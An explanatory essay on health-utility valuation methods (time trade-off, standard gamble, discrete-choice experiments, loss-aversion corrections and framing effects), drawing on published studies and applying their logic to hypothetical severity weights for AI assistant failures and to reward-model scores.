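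The parametric correction is a more serious problem for the result. It gave almost the same TTO weights as the nonparametric one, but its SG weights stayed well above its TTO weights. For the mildest state, the gap was 0.102, larger than the 0.085 before any correction. Lipman and colleagues think the difference comes from the smooth curve for probability weighting, and they prefer straight lines because these can follow any pattern in a student's answers. But straight lines will also follow mistakes, and the students did make some, since their averages on several repeated questions differed significantly from their first answers. Whether the SG and the TTO agree therefore depends on whether the analyst fits a smooth curve or straight lines to five measured probabilities per student.

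The underlying valuations were noisy too. Of the 97 students, 29 (almost a third) broke *dominance* somewhere in a set of three states, which means that they gave one state a lower value than another that was no better on any dimension. Removing these students didn't change the main results. The researchers suggest that students may have no precise preferences between such mild states, but the correction needs exact numbers from each student.

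The corrected weights also look too low. The Dutch value set gives state 21211 a weight of 0.876, a loss of 0.124 from full health. The students' TTO answers give a loss of 0.335 before correction and 0.508 after, about four times the Dutch figure. Young, healthy students may well value the state differently from the Dutch public, and the interviews also differed. But the correction widens the gap, and it is hard to believe that most people would give up half their remaining life to avoid slight problems with walking and everyday tasks.

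### A truer preference, or the analyst's own?

The case for correcting TTO and SG results is that both methods are supposed to measure how people feel about a state of health, but people's answers also depend on their attitudes to risk and to losing years. If the two methods distort one underlying preference in different ways, removing the distortions should bring the results together, and in the nonparametric analysis it did.

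In *The Corrective Approach*, the same three researchers warn that their correction may produce agreement just by squeezing all the weights towards the middle of the scale, where they would be close to each other whatever people preferred. Earlier work outside health had found such compression. Full health always stays at 1, so compression also widens the gap between full health and even a slight problem.

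That gap can change decisions. For example, a health service might compare a treatment that cures people in state 21211 with one that prevents people in the same state from worsening to 32341. With the uncorrected TTO weights, the cure gains 0.335 a year and the prevention 0.275. With the corrected weights, the cure gains 0.508 and the prevention 0.213. A health service that saw little difference between them would now strongly favor the cure.

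Correcting the weights also changes the cost per QALY. Lipman and colleagues consider a treatment that costs €20,000 a year for 30 years and cures people in state 31221. With the uncorrected weights, one QALY costs about €50,600 under TTO and €68,000 under SG. With the corrected weights, it costs about €35,800 and €36,800, so the two methods nearly agree, at a lower cost than either gave before.

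Loss aversion may not be a mistake. Someone who refuses a 25% risk of death may care twice as much about keeping what she has as about getting something better, and she may still do so after reflection. Lipman and colleagues accept that loss aversion could be a real preference, but they propose removing it from the weights and letting policymakers give extra weight to preventing losses if they think that is justified. This keeps the two judgments separate, but the person who answered the survey no longer decides how much her losses matter.

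In *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023) asked 66 students at German universities whether corrected or uncorrected TTO weights better described their views. They elicited each student's weights for three states, corrected them, explained what a QALY is, and showed the student both numbers. The correction lowered the mean weight for 21211, the mildest state, from 0.809 to 0.587. Most students said the uncorrected weight described their view better, although the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest state. However, when the students set a value themselves on a line from death to full health, they tended to move in the direction of the correction. The researchers conclude that TTO weights need correcting, but that this correction doesn't make them more valid.

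Lipman and colleagues found much the same in their 2022 study of 150 Dutch adults. They showed people the weights implied by their TTO answers and let them change the numbers. Depending on the state, between 38% and 69% left the weight unchanged, and those who changed it more often lowered it. For state 13313, the mean was 0.80 before people made changes and 0.76 after, whereas the correction gave 0.70. The formula may correct too much, or people may have stayed too close to the number on the screen, as they often do. The researchers can't tell which, and they note that it is debatable whether people have "true" utilities for a method to discover. If people form their preferences while answering the question, there is no existing utility for a correction to recover.

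The correction also depends heavily on which reference point the analyst assumes, most clearly in the lead-time TTO for states worse than death. The respondent might regard the whole twenty-year life as her starting point, or only its ten healthy years. In the 2022 study, the mean weight of the worst state, 55555, was −0.68 before correction. With the same answers, it became −0.94 under one assumption and −3.41 under the other. No research was available to show which reference point people use, so the corrected weight depends at least partly on the analyst's untested assumption.

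Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, had a similar problem when they asked 100 adults in the United Kingdom to value six states for themselves and for a ten-year-old child. A few respondents who would hardly gamble with years of life had λ values as high as 25, which the researchers capped at 5. Even with the cap, correcting the weights that adults gave the worst state for themselves lowered the mean from −0.18 to −1.62 and raised the standard deviation from 0.62 to 2.53. They advise some caution about correcting for loss aversion alone, because the extra error seems undesirable.

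These three later studies confirm that most people are loss averse about years of life and that correcting for this lowers the weights. All three used only the TTO, so they don't test whether the correction makes the two methods' weights converge. The earlier finding that it does still needs to be replicated in a sample of the general public.

Severity weights depend on the ratio between losses, which differs much less between the two methods than the weights themselves do. In the 2019 experiment, the loss from the worst of the three states was 1.8 times the loss from the mildest in the TTO and 1.9 times in the SG. The SG made every loss smaller by roughly the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio. Correcting the answers, however, reduces the ratio to about 1.4 in both methods. For an analyst who needs only the relative severity of non-fatal states, whether to correct the answers therefore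 matters more than which method to use.

Comparisons with death do depend on the method, because the loss from death is fixed at 1. Based on the students' SG answers, a year lost to death counts as much as four years in the mildest state. The figure falls to three years with their TTO answers and two after the correction.

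## How does a discrete-choice experiment produce weights?

In a discrete-choice experiment (DCE), respondents choose between described options, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate the weights from those choices. Respondents don't have to say how many years of life, or what risk of death, would make two options equal. Because people can make the choices without an interviewer, researchers can run the survey online.

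Each option combines several *attributes*, and each attribute takes one of a few *levels*. In the EQ-5D-5L, these are the five dimensions and their five levels. The options that a respondent sees together form a *choice set*. A choice set about AI assistants might ask which of these two months she would rather have:

| | Month with assistant A | Month with assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of your private data | one | none |
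| Needless refusals | none | one |
| Wrong medical advice | none | none |

The 3,125 states of the EQ-5D-5L form almost 4.9 million pairs, so researchers need an *experimental design* that selects the few pairs people will see. In an *orthogonal* design, the levels of different attributes vary independently, so researchers can separate the effect of pain from the effect of immobility. An *efficient* design gives up some of this independence to use the pairs that should yield the most precise estimates. It may rely on a rough guess at the weights, and a bad guess makes it less efficient. Designers also tend to avoid pairs in which one option is at least as good on every attribute, because nearly everyone picks that option and the choice reveals no trade-off.

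### From choices to coefficients

The statistical model goes back to the psychologist Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people perceive the value of a thing with some random error. According to Krabbe, Marschak brought the idea into economics in 1960 as the *random utility* model. McFadden extended it to options made up of attributes while studying how planners chose routes for freeways.

In this model, the utility of an option is V + ε. V is the sum of the coefficients of the option's levels, and ε is an error that changes from one choice to the next. The error covers lapses of attention as well as anything the researcher didn't measure. The respondent picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the errors follow a certain bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability that she picks A over B is

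P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B))).

This is the *logit* formula. It gives 50% when the two options are equally good and approaches 100% as A gets better. The analyst's software searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose the estimated coefficients are −1.2 for a leak of private data and −0.3 for a needless refusal, with no failure counting as 0 (the numbers are invented). In the choice set above, V is −1.2 for assistant A and −0.3 for B. The difference is 0.9, so people would choose B, avoiding the leak, in 1 / (1 + e^−0.9), or about 71%, of such pairs.

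The ratio of the coefficients is 4, so a leak has four times the weight of a refusal. The percentages don't show this directly, because 71 to 29 is only about 2.5 to 1. The ratio also doesn't establish that four refusals are as bad as one leak, because each further refusal might not add another 0.3. To find out, the researchers would have to include months with several refusals.

### What choices can't determine

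The formula depends only on the difference between V(A) and V(B). If we add 5 to the value of every option, all the predicted choices stay the same, so we can't determine where zero is from choices alone, however many we collect.

Choices can't determine the size of the unit either. Suppose respondents to a second survey have the same preferences but are tired, so their errors are twice as large. The software can't estimate the size of the errors separately from preferences, so it fixes that size by convention and halves the coefficients, to −0.6 and −0.15. The share who avoid the leak falls to 61%. Someone who compared only the coefficients for a leak would conclude that the second group cares half as much about privacy. But the ratio of the two coefficients is 4 in both surveys, because larger errors shrink both by the same factor.

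A ratio of coefficients still depends on which level is set to zero. Suppose the coefficients are −0.3 for refusals, −0.9 for wrong medical advice and −1.2 for leaks. A leak is then 1.33 times as bad as wrong advice. If every option in the survey contained exactly one of these failures, the analyst could instead use refusals as the reference level. Refusals would get 0, wrong advice −0.6 and leaks −0.9. The predicted choices would be the same, but a leak would now appear 1.5 times as bad as wrong advice, and refusals would appear harmless.

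Each attribute therefore needs a level that respondents understand as "no harm". If the reference level is "the assistant keeps your data for a year but does not leak it", some respondents will already see harm in it, and the coefficient for a leak will measure only the extra harm from the leak.

With such a level, an analyst can compare AI failures with each other by giving a refusal a weight of 1 and a leak a weight of 4. Health economists also have to find where death lies on the scale.

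### Three ways to anchor the scale

*Developing an Australian utility value set for the Early Childhood Oral Health Impact Scale-4D*, which deals with children's dental problems, describes duration as the most commonly adopted anchor. Each option then says how long the person lives in the state before dying. Feng, Hole and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, write the utility of t years in a state as

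U = βt + λt + ε,

where β is the value of a year in full health and λ is what the health problems take away from each year. The weight of the state is the value of a year in it divided by the value of a year in full health:

weight = (β + λ) / β = 1 + λ/β.

If β is 0.40 and λ is −0.10, a year in the state is worth 0.30, and the weight is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If λ is −0.50, the weight is −0.25, so the state is worse than being dead. Noise in the answers cancels because the weight is a ratio. A life of zero years sets the zero point of the scale.

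The formula requires people to multiply the severity of health problems by how long they last. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* notes that researchers dispute whether respondents do this. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) had 299 British adults make such choices for themselves and for a ten-year-old child. When choosing for the child, people seemed to pay more attention to the length of life than to the health problems, and the model gave some states higher values than clearly milder ones.

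Duration also makes the task harder. A pair of EQ-5D-5L states with durations contains 12 pieces of information, all of which can change from one question to the next. In a study by Feng and colleagues, about 70% of the respondents who did this task said they sometimes really didn't know which option to choose. In versions where one option was always a shorter life in full health, between 46% and 56% said this.

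Another way to anchor the scale is to offer death as an option. Ramos-Goñi, Rivero-Arias and colleagues (2013), in *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, showed 400 people in Barcelona pairs of health states and also asked whether each state was worse than being dead. The coefficient for being dead was −6.49, and the five coefficients for the worst state, 55555, summed to −5.84. Dividing by 6.49 and adding 1 puts dead at 0 and gives the worst state a weight of 1 − 5.84/6.49 = 0.10.

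About half of these people never judged any state to be worse than dead. Some may believe, perhaps for religious reasons, that no state could be. The random utility model can't represent such a person, because it assumes that anyone would sometimes choose death if the alternative were bad enough. Her answers therefore lower the model's estimate for death on the scale it shares with pain and immobility, which makes every health problem look milder. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn that the zero is likely to be in the wrong place when a sample includes such people. Leaving them out of the Barcelona analysis lowered the value of the worst state from 0.10 to −0.004. But their refusal to choose death may be a sincere preference, so leaving them out changes whose values the weights represent.

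The third approach takes its anchor from a time trade-off (TTO). In its simplest form, the analyst rescales the DCE coefficients to match the TTO weight of the worst state. The Barcelona respondents also did a lead-time TTO, which gave the worst state a weight of −0.535, a loss of 1.535 from full health. In a DCE model without the questions about death, the same state had a total loss of 6.491, so Ramos-Goñi and colleagues divided every coefficient by 6.491 / 1.535, or 4.228. Any error in the TTO weight therefore affects the whole scale. The anchor here was doubtful, because the same TTO model gave a person with only slight trouble walking a weight below 0.55, which the researchers call "ridiculous".

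A *hybrid* model uses all the TTO answers instead of a single weight. In *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* (Garratt, Stavem and colleagues, 2024), 1,237 people each valued ten states by composite TTO and chose between two states seven times. The model fitted one set of coefficients to both kinds of answer, with an extra parameter for the difference in scale. The TTO answers fix the zero and the unit, and the choices add information about the relative importance of the dimensions.

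Adding the choice data made the Norwegian estimates more precise. The standard error of the coefficient fell by about a third for mobility and by almost half for usual activities. Predictions of the TTO values hardly improved, with the typical error falling from 0.078 to 0.076. A hybrid model assumes that both tasks reveal the same preferences. If they don't, its coefficients are a compromise between two sets of preferences.

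### How much the anchor matters

Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, compared anchors using the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. Each respondent answered 18 two-part questions. In the first part, respondents chose between two lives of equal length with different health problems. In the second, they compared one of these lives with a third option, which was a shorter life in full health in 15 questions and immediate death in the other three.

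The researchers analysed the choices in four ways. They set zero at either immediate death or a life of zero length, and they either counted every year equally or let later years count for less. The two zeros should coincide, since dying now and living for zero years are the same. But when every year counted equally, immediate death had a value of −2.1 on a scale where a life of zero length is 0 and a year in full health is 1. When later years could count for less, the value was −0.28. People seem to dislike the words "immediate death" more than the loss of the years.

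The last column of the table divides the loss from the worst state by the loss from state 22222, which has slight problems on every dimension. These ratios come from adding up the coefficients that Pullenayegum and colleagues published. The bottom row shows results from an earlier composite TTO survey in the same country.

| Analysis | Weight of 55555 | Loss from 55555 ÷ loss from 22222 |
|---|---|---|
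| Equal years, zero at immediate death | 0.34 | 5.1 |
| Equal years, zero at no duration | −1.03 | 5.1 |
| Later years count for less, zero at immediate death | −0.21 | 7.5 |
| Later years count for less, zero at no duration | −0.54 | 7.5 |
| Composite TTO | −0.61 | 14.7 |

The same answers can imply that the worst state is well worth living in or that it is much worse than being dead. Pullenayegum and colleagues recommend setting zero at no duration and giving later years less weight, because this comes closest to the TTO results. At their estimated discount rate of 23% a year, ten years are worth only four to five times as much as the first year. The match with the TTO is a good reason to think that an online DCE could replace costly interviews. It is weaker evidence that −0.54 is correct, because the TTO has its own distortions, including a floor at −1.

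The last column matters more for severity weights. Moving the zero from immediate death to no duration multiplies every loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratios. The treatment of time and the choice of method do change them. The recommended DCE analysis and the TTO give the worst state nearly the same value, but that state is almost 15 times as bad as a state of slight problems in the TTO and less than eight times as bad in the DCE. One likely reason is that many people in a TTO give up no time for slight problems, whereas in a DCE they can show a mild dislike without giving anything up. The two surveys also had different respondents, which may explain part of the difference.

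*Comparison of four value sets derived using different TTO and DCE approaches* (Shiroiwa, Murata and colleagues, 2024) found a similar spread in Japan. The study valued the AP-7D, a questionnaire developed for East and Southeast Asia, with about 1,000 people for the TTO and 2,700 for each of three DCEs. The worst state got −0.101 by composite TTO and −0.116 by a plain DCE converted to the TTO scale. A DCE with duration gave −0.706, and one that added immediate death as a third option gave −0.306. The researchers suggest that Japanese respondents are reluctant to choose death but don't think of a shorter life in the same way. They also counted every year equally, which gave the worst state a much lower value in Trinidad and Tobago.

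In this study, the ratios also changed. Severe pain was 1.9 times as bad as a severe lack of energy in the TTO, 1.4 times in the DCE with duration, and 4.6 times in the DCE with immediate death. Moving the zero point can't change these ratios, so the kind of question must have affected how people weighed the problems against each other, unless the samples happened to differ.

### Best-worst scaling and acceptable risk

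In *best-worst scaling*, respondents pick the best and worst items from a list of three or more. With five AI failures on the list, these two picks settle seven of the ten possible pairwise comparisons. The items can be single failures, the features of one option, or whole options. Shiroiwa and colleagues used whole options, asking people to pick the best and worst from a list of two health states and immediate death. Analysts usually fit a form of the logit model to the picks, so the scores have no natural zero unless "no failure" is on the list.

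Medical researchers also use DCEs to find the largest risk of a side effect that people would accept for a given benefit. Suppose relief from daily pain adds 0.9 to an option's utility and each percentage point of risk of a serious infection subtracts 0.15. People would then accept a risk of up to 0.9 / 0.15 = 6 percentage points. This use of a DCE resembles a standard gamble with a side effect in place of death. The calculation assumes that every percentage point lowers utility by the same amount, which researchers can check by estimating a separate coefficient for each level of risk.

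We can use the same arithmetic to test AI weights against common sense. If a leak is four times as bad as a needless refusal, and risk counts in proportion to its probability, a user should accept a 25% chance of a leak to avoid one refusal. I suspect hardly anyone would, which suggests that my invented ratio is much too low.

### Ignored attributes, mixed tastes and hypothetical choices

Many respondents ignore some attributes, although the model assumes that they consider all of them. Suppose half of them skip the line about leaks, and the other half weigh it at −1.2. When two options differ only in a leak, the attentive half avoid the leak 77% of the time and the others 50%. The combined share is 63%, which corresponds to a coefficient of −0.55. If everyone reads the line about refusals, the model estimates that a leak is less than twice as bad as a refusal, although the attentive half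 consider it four times as bad.

Researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored or infer this from their choices. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* describes the evidence on which method works better as inconclusive. In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) inferred it for 1,432 Australians, who each chose one state from each of 21 pairs of EQ-5D-5L health states. They used a model that sorts people into groups that ignore different attributes. With ordinary designs, they estimated that only 22% to 28% of people considered all five attributes.

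One remedy is *overlap*, giving both options the same level on some dimensions so that there is less to compare. With two of the five dimensions overlapping, the share of respondents who considered every dimension rose to between 28% and 54%, depending on the type of design. But in three of the four types, overlap also raised the estimated share who ignored every dimension and chose at random, in one case from 8.5% to 22.9%. The model also assumes that everyone who considers a dimension gives it the same weight, so someone who reads the line about pain but doesn't mind pain looks the same as someone who skipped it.

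People's tastes differ, and an average can hide this. Suppose half the users have coefficients of −2.0 for a leak and −0.1 for a refusal, and the other half have −0.4 and −0.5. The averages are −1.2 and −0.3, so the ratio is 4 again. But the first group considers a leak 20 times as bad as a refusal, and the second considers it slightly less bad. Pullenayegum and colleagues used a *mixed logit* model, which lets the coefficients vary from person to person and estimates how widely they spread. Feng and colleagues used a *latent class* model, which divides respondents into a few groups, each with its own coefficients. With either model, we still have to decide whose ratio to use.

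The plain logit model also assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding a third option doesn't change the relative popularity of the first two. Suppose users are evenly split between a cautious assistant and a permissive one, and a near copy of the permissive one is released. The model predicts that each will get a third of the users. More likely, the cautious assistant would keep its half and the two permissive ones would share the rest. The simplest remedy is to show only two options at a time. With larger choice sets, analysts can use a mixed logit or a *nested* logit, which groups similar options together.

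Finally, respondents don't have to live with the choices they make in a survey. People often say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. If respondents exaggerated everything in the same proportion, the ratios between the weights would stay the same, but they may well exaggerate some things more than others. Many people who say they care about privacy accept an app's terms without reading them. Researchers sometimes warn respondents about this tendency or tell them that the results will influence a real decision. A better check is to compare the answers with real behavior, for example by letting people choose which of two assistants they will keep using. That works for refusals, but exposing users to real leaks to see how they react would be unethical.

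### Reward models use the same formula

A *reward model* is a program that scores an AI assistant's answers according to how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to train the assistant. To build one, they commonly show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit scores r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logit formula for pairs, known in this form as the *Bradley-Terry* model. Developers already have these scores in large numbers, but low scores aren't ready-made severity weights, because they have the same limitations as DCE coefficients. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. When people only compare answers to the same request, the constant can differ from one request to the next. A score of −3 therefore doesn't mean "three units of harm", and an answer that scores −3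 needn't be worse than an answer to a different request that scores −1.

The gap between two scores is also a poor guide to severity, because it depends on how often people agree. Suppose 95% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The gap in scores is then about 2.9. If a leak of private data is hard to spot, perhaps only 77% prefer the answer without it, which gives a gap of 1.2. The spelling mistake would then appear more than twice as bad as the leak.

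A well-designed DCE guards against this by making respondents choose between failures. A respondent who has to choose between an answer with a spelling mistake and one with a clearly labelled leak will almost certainly accept the spelling mistake. Developers could also collect such comparisons for reward models and use the score of a harmless answer to the same request as the zero. The people comparing the answers would still have to notice the leak.

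## How far do wording and task design move the weights?

Designers of valuation surveys have to choose a first offer, a time horizon, and a person for respondents to imagine in each health state. These choices shouldn't affect how bad moderate pain is, but they do affect people's answers. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. Some framing effects multiply every loss from full health by the same factor, which leaves the ratios between severity weights unchanged. Others add or subtract a constant, which changes those ratios. Subtracting 0.1 from every loss, for example, turns losses of 0.2 and 1.0 into 0.1 and 0.9, so the more severe state goes from five times as bad as the milder one to nine times as bad.

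### The first offer

An interviewer has to start the search for the point of indifference at some value, and people's answers tend to end up closer to that value than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, which is unrelated to the anchors that fix a scale at dead and full health.

Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, looked for anchoring on the first offer among 1,249 members of a Norwegian web panel. Each valued eight states from the older version of the EQ-5D, which has three levels per dimension, so 33333 is the worst state. In the main experiment, 484 people did a lead-time time trade-off (TTO), with ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. Each person's first offer of healthy life was set at random between 10 and 20 years, and later offers moved up or down a year at a time.

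Each extra year in the first offer raised the final answer by about 0.19 years. Over the full range of first offers, that adds up to a 0.19 difference in the mean weight. A few people may have accepted the first offer just to finish sooner, but leaving out those answers only lowered the estimate to 0.16.

These figures exclude 73 people whose answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task. With everyone included, the difference is 0.37. I would give the larger figure some weight, because the exclusions removed 28% of the people with the two lowest first offers and only 4% of those with the two highest. One reason for exclusion was valuing every state at or below dead, and a low first offer makes people more likely to do that.

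The other 765 respondents did an older form of TTO. Some first chose between ten years in the state and immediate death, and others between ten years in the state and five healthy years. The second group's weights were 0.09 higher after exclusions and about 0.40 higher without them. The mention of death may have caused some of this difference.

The first offer hardly changed the order of the eight states or the distances between them, so it has little effect on estimates of how much a patient gains by moving from one state to another. But it did change how far each state is from full health, which is what severity weights depend on. In Augestad and colleagues' regression, the loss from 33333 is about four and a half times the loss from the mildest state, 11211, when the first offer is lowest, and about seven times when it is highest.

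Augestad and colleagues suggest choosing the first offer at random for each respondent, so that high and low offers partly offset each other. This works best for states in the middle of the scale. For a mild state whose true weight is 0.95, nearly every first offer is too low, which pulls answers down on average. For a terrible state, most first offers are too high. Random offers would therefore make mild states look worse and terrible states better, bringing their severity weights closer together.

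### Small steps or separate choices

The order of the offers also affects the weights. In *titration*, the interviewer starts with the highest offer and removes one unit of time at each step. In a *ping-pong* search, the offers alternate between high and low values and gradually close in on the respondent's answer. Attema and colleagues report that titration gives weights 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong. Titration also lets respondents notice that some answers end the questioning sooner than others.

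An interviewer can ask how many healthy years are as good as ten years in a wheelchair. She can also reverse the question and ask how many years in a wheelchair are as good as seven healthy ones. Someone who answered "seven" to the first question should answer "ten" to the second, but according to Attema and colleagues, the reversed question generally gives much lower weights.

To avoid such effects, researchers can drop the search and ask separate questions. Feng and colleagues gave 6,618 people in the United Kingdom 12 unrelated choices each, in one of eight versions of an online survey. Two versions were discrete-choice experiments (DCEs) with duration. In the other six, one option was always a shorter life in full health, as in a TTO, but each question used a new state and a new length of life. Half of the versions showed the options in a table and half showed them as coloured bars.

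State 22222 in the five-level EQ-5D (slight problems on every dimension) had a weight of 0.72 in the DCE that used a table. In one of the TTO-like versions, which had lead time and coloured bars, its weight was −0.03, so a life with slight problems was valued as worse than being dead. The ratio between losses also changed, with the loss from the worst state falling from about six times the loss from 22222 in the DCE to one and a half times in the TTO-like version.

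Many respondents seem to have compared the health descriptions and ignored the years. In the six TTO-like versions, between 7% and 23% of respondents chose the shorter healthy life every time. One said that full health is priceless, even if it lasts only a year. Excluding everyone who always chose the same kind of option raised the weights by only 0.14 on average, so other respondents must have neglected the years too.

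Stepwise interviews have the opposite flaw, since many people refuse to give up any time to avoid a slight problem. The steps may make people focus on the years, because nothing else changes from one offer to the next. Feng and colleagues did not run an ordinary TTO alongside the eight versions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from removing the steps.

The study did include a comprehension check, which over 90% of respondents passed by choosing ten years in full health over ten years with mild problems. But someone who always picks full health, regardless of the number of years, would also pass. A survey about AI assistants could have the same problem if every question offered a harmless but slower assistant. Respondents might always pick the harmless one without considering its speed, and a check comparing two equally slow assistants would not detect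 this.

### Short and long horizons

Matza and colleagues compared their ten-year and life-expectancy horizons in the standard gamble (SG) as well as the TTO. The table gives the mean weights for hip arthritis in their second sample. The last column is the loss from severe arthritis divided by the loss from mild arthritis, calculated from those means.

| Method and horizon | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe loss ÷ mild loss |
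|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTO, 10 years | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 3.8 |
| TTO, life expectancy | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| SG, 10 years | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| SG, life expectancy | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 4.3 |

With the longer horizon, the weight of severe arthritis fell by 0.08 in the SG, more than it did in the TTO, even though in theory the horizon should not affect the SG because the length of life cancels out of its formula. The ratios between the losses changed much less than the weights, because the longer horizon made every loss somewhat larger by broadly similar proportions. An analyst who needs only the relative severity of these states could therefore use either horizon.

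In a lead-time TTO, researchers also have to choose how many healthy years to add before the illness. *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation* reports a comparison in China where the mean weight was 0.35 with ten years of lead time and 0.43 with five. Part of this gap arises because a shorter lead time raises the lowest possible weight. But the share of answers at or above zero also rose, from 81% to 87%, and a higher minimum doesn't explain that because it only makes negative answers less negative. Versteegh and colleagues found that adding the healthy years after the illness instead, called *lag-time* TTO, gave lower weights, especially with a longer time frame.

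A long time horizon can prevent a time trade-off from registering a temporary harm. In a pilot described in *Health state utilities associated with post-surgical Staphylococcus aureus infections*, participants valued infections that affected only the first year of a hypothetical life. When that life lasted ten years and the smallest step was six months, many would give up no time. Lives of one and two years, with steps of one and two months, revealed differences between infections and gave almost identical patterns of weights. The researchers chose one year for the main study. Most harms from AI assistants are also brief, so a short horizon would suit them better.

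### For oneself, for another adult or for a child

A survey could ask how bad it would be if an assistant leaked your data, or if it leaked another user's. In health, the best-studied version of this choice concerns the EQ-5D-Y, a questionnaire for children and adolescents. Under its valuation protocol, adults value each health state for a ten-year-old child, while for the adult EQ-5D they imagine being in the state themselves. The EQ-5D-Y task therefore differs in two ways, because the adult is deciding for someone else and that person is a child.

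Lipman, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021), in *Self vs. other, child vs. adult*, separated the two changes. They had 205 students value five states from four perspectives: for themselves, for someone else their age, for themselves as a ten-year-old, and for another ten-year-old. Deciding for someone else raised TTO weights by about 0.03, perhaps because some people feel they have no right to give up another person's years. The effect was barely significant and disappeared when the researchers controlled for severity differently.

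Thinking of a child had no consistent effect on the average, because it moved people in opposite directions. A student who gave a higher weight for a child than for an adult when deciding for herself usually did so when deciding for others too, so the disagreement between students was more than noise. Students also made more mistakes for children, giving a worse state a higher value 208 times when valuing for another child and 79 times when valuing for themselves, out of 1,406 possible cases for each perspective.

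Other experiments found much larger shifts. In the TTO that Shah and colleagues used, 23% of respondents considered the worst state, 33333, better than being dead for themselves, and 42% considered it better for a ten-year-old. In the DCE with duration, the state's weight was −0.80 for an adult and 0.06 for a child. That gap of 0.86 shrank to 0.42 when the model discounted later years, so its size depends partly on the analyst's choice of model. The wording of the states also differed slightly, because the researchers used the adult questionnaire for one perspective and the child version for the other.

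When asked to rank the dimensions, the same respondents put usual activities first and anxiety or depression third for themselves, but swapped the two for a child. Unlike a longer horizon, this change affects the ratios directly, and rescaling can't undo it.

*Can adult weights be used to value child health states* (Kind, Klose and colleagues, 2015) used a simple rating scale and found the opposite effect in Germany, Spain and England, with lower values for children than for adults. *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L* (Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues, 2025) found no overall difference among 200 Hungarian adults, with a mean weight of 0.28 from both perspectives.

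The Hungarian study reports that weights were higher for children when the state was better than dead (0.63 against 0.60) and lower for children when it was worse than dead (−0.61 against −0.53). I doubt this pattern means much, because the researchers sorted the answers by the value given for the child. If someone's answers vary slightly each time she is asked, an answer for the child that happens to be high is more likely to land in the "better than dead" group, and her answer for herself will tend to be lower. The reverse happens in the other group. Sorting this way would produce the pattern even if nobody cared whether the patient was a child.

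People may also avoid weighing how bad a state is when the question involves a child. Lipman and Reckers-Droog (2024), in *Comparing heuristic valuation processes between health state valuation from child and adult*, describe earlier interviews in which some adults would give up two of a ten-year-old's next ten years but no more, because the child would then reach 18 and, in their view, should make any further decision. This produces a weight of 0.8 however bad the state is. The two researchers reanalysed answers from about 800 people in four countries and found more weights of exactly 0.8, 1 and 0 for children than for adults.

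Even careful respondents have to decide whom to imagine. In the focus groups described in *Valuing child and adolescent health*, some participants thought of their own child, some of a sick child they had known, and others of nobody in particular. For "another adult", many thought of an elderly relative. A survey that asks about harm to "a user" would leave the same choice open, so one respondent might picture a software engineer who checks everything and another a lonely teenager.

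### Names and descriptions

Respondents may value the same symptoms differently if they are told what causes them. Rowen, Brazier and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of labelling on health state values*, asked 241 members of the British public to value eight states by TTO. The descriptions were essentially the same for everyone, but some attributed the symptoms to cancer, some to irritable bowel syndrome, and some to no named disease. McTaggart Cowan (2015) reports in *Do the general population have a preference to avoid cancer* that the cancer label lowered the values, significantly so for the more severe states. A label that lowers the values of severe states but not mild ones makes the loss from a severe state larger relative to the loss from a mild one.

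But the evidence on labels is mixed. McTaggart Cowan also lists a 1993 study by Gerard and colleagues in which a cancer label made no difference, and Attema and colleagues cite one study in which labels and framing had no apparent effect.

Whether to remove the label depends on what it adds. The word "cancer" may make a respondent think of an early death. If the analyst counts the lost years separately, a weight lowered by that thought counts them twice, and the label should be removed. But people may also dread cancer itself, apart from its symptoms and the risk of dying, and removing the label would then leave part of what makes the illness bad out of the weight.

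The wording of an AI harm can change how severe respondents think it is. "Privacy violation" sounds worse than "the assistant repeated your work email address to a colleague", even when both describe the same event. A respondent who sees only the category name may imagine a leaked medical record. Respondents may also judge bad medical advice more harshly if they learn that it came from an AI rather than a website, either because they expect the error to reach more people or because they object to machines giving such advice. The analyst should count the number of people affected separately, but the objection to machines could belong in the weight.

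Researchers also have to choose an order for the questions. Attema and colleagues cite evidence that weights are more precise when respondents value a mild state first. Their checklist of 25 features of TTO studies includes the order of the states but not the order of the dimensions within a state, even though a tired respondent may read only the first two lines of each description. In an online survey, researchers can easily vary that order between respondents and check whether the weights change.

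### One protocol or several?

Researchers can respond to framing effects by fixing a single protocol, so that differences between studies can't come from different first offers, search procedures or horizons. Health services need this because they compare treatments whose benefits were estimated by different teams. In 2013, Attema and colleagues knew of only one institute, NICE, that had issued guidance on how to run a TTO study. They called for more standardisation but conceded that for most features of the task nobody could say which option was best. They write that the lead-time task in the EQ-5D-5L protocol was chosen partly on "arbitrary grounds", and they describe the protocol as a status quo that should make studies comparable for some years.

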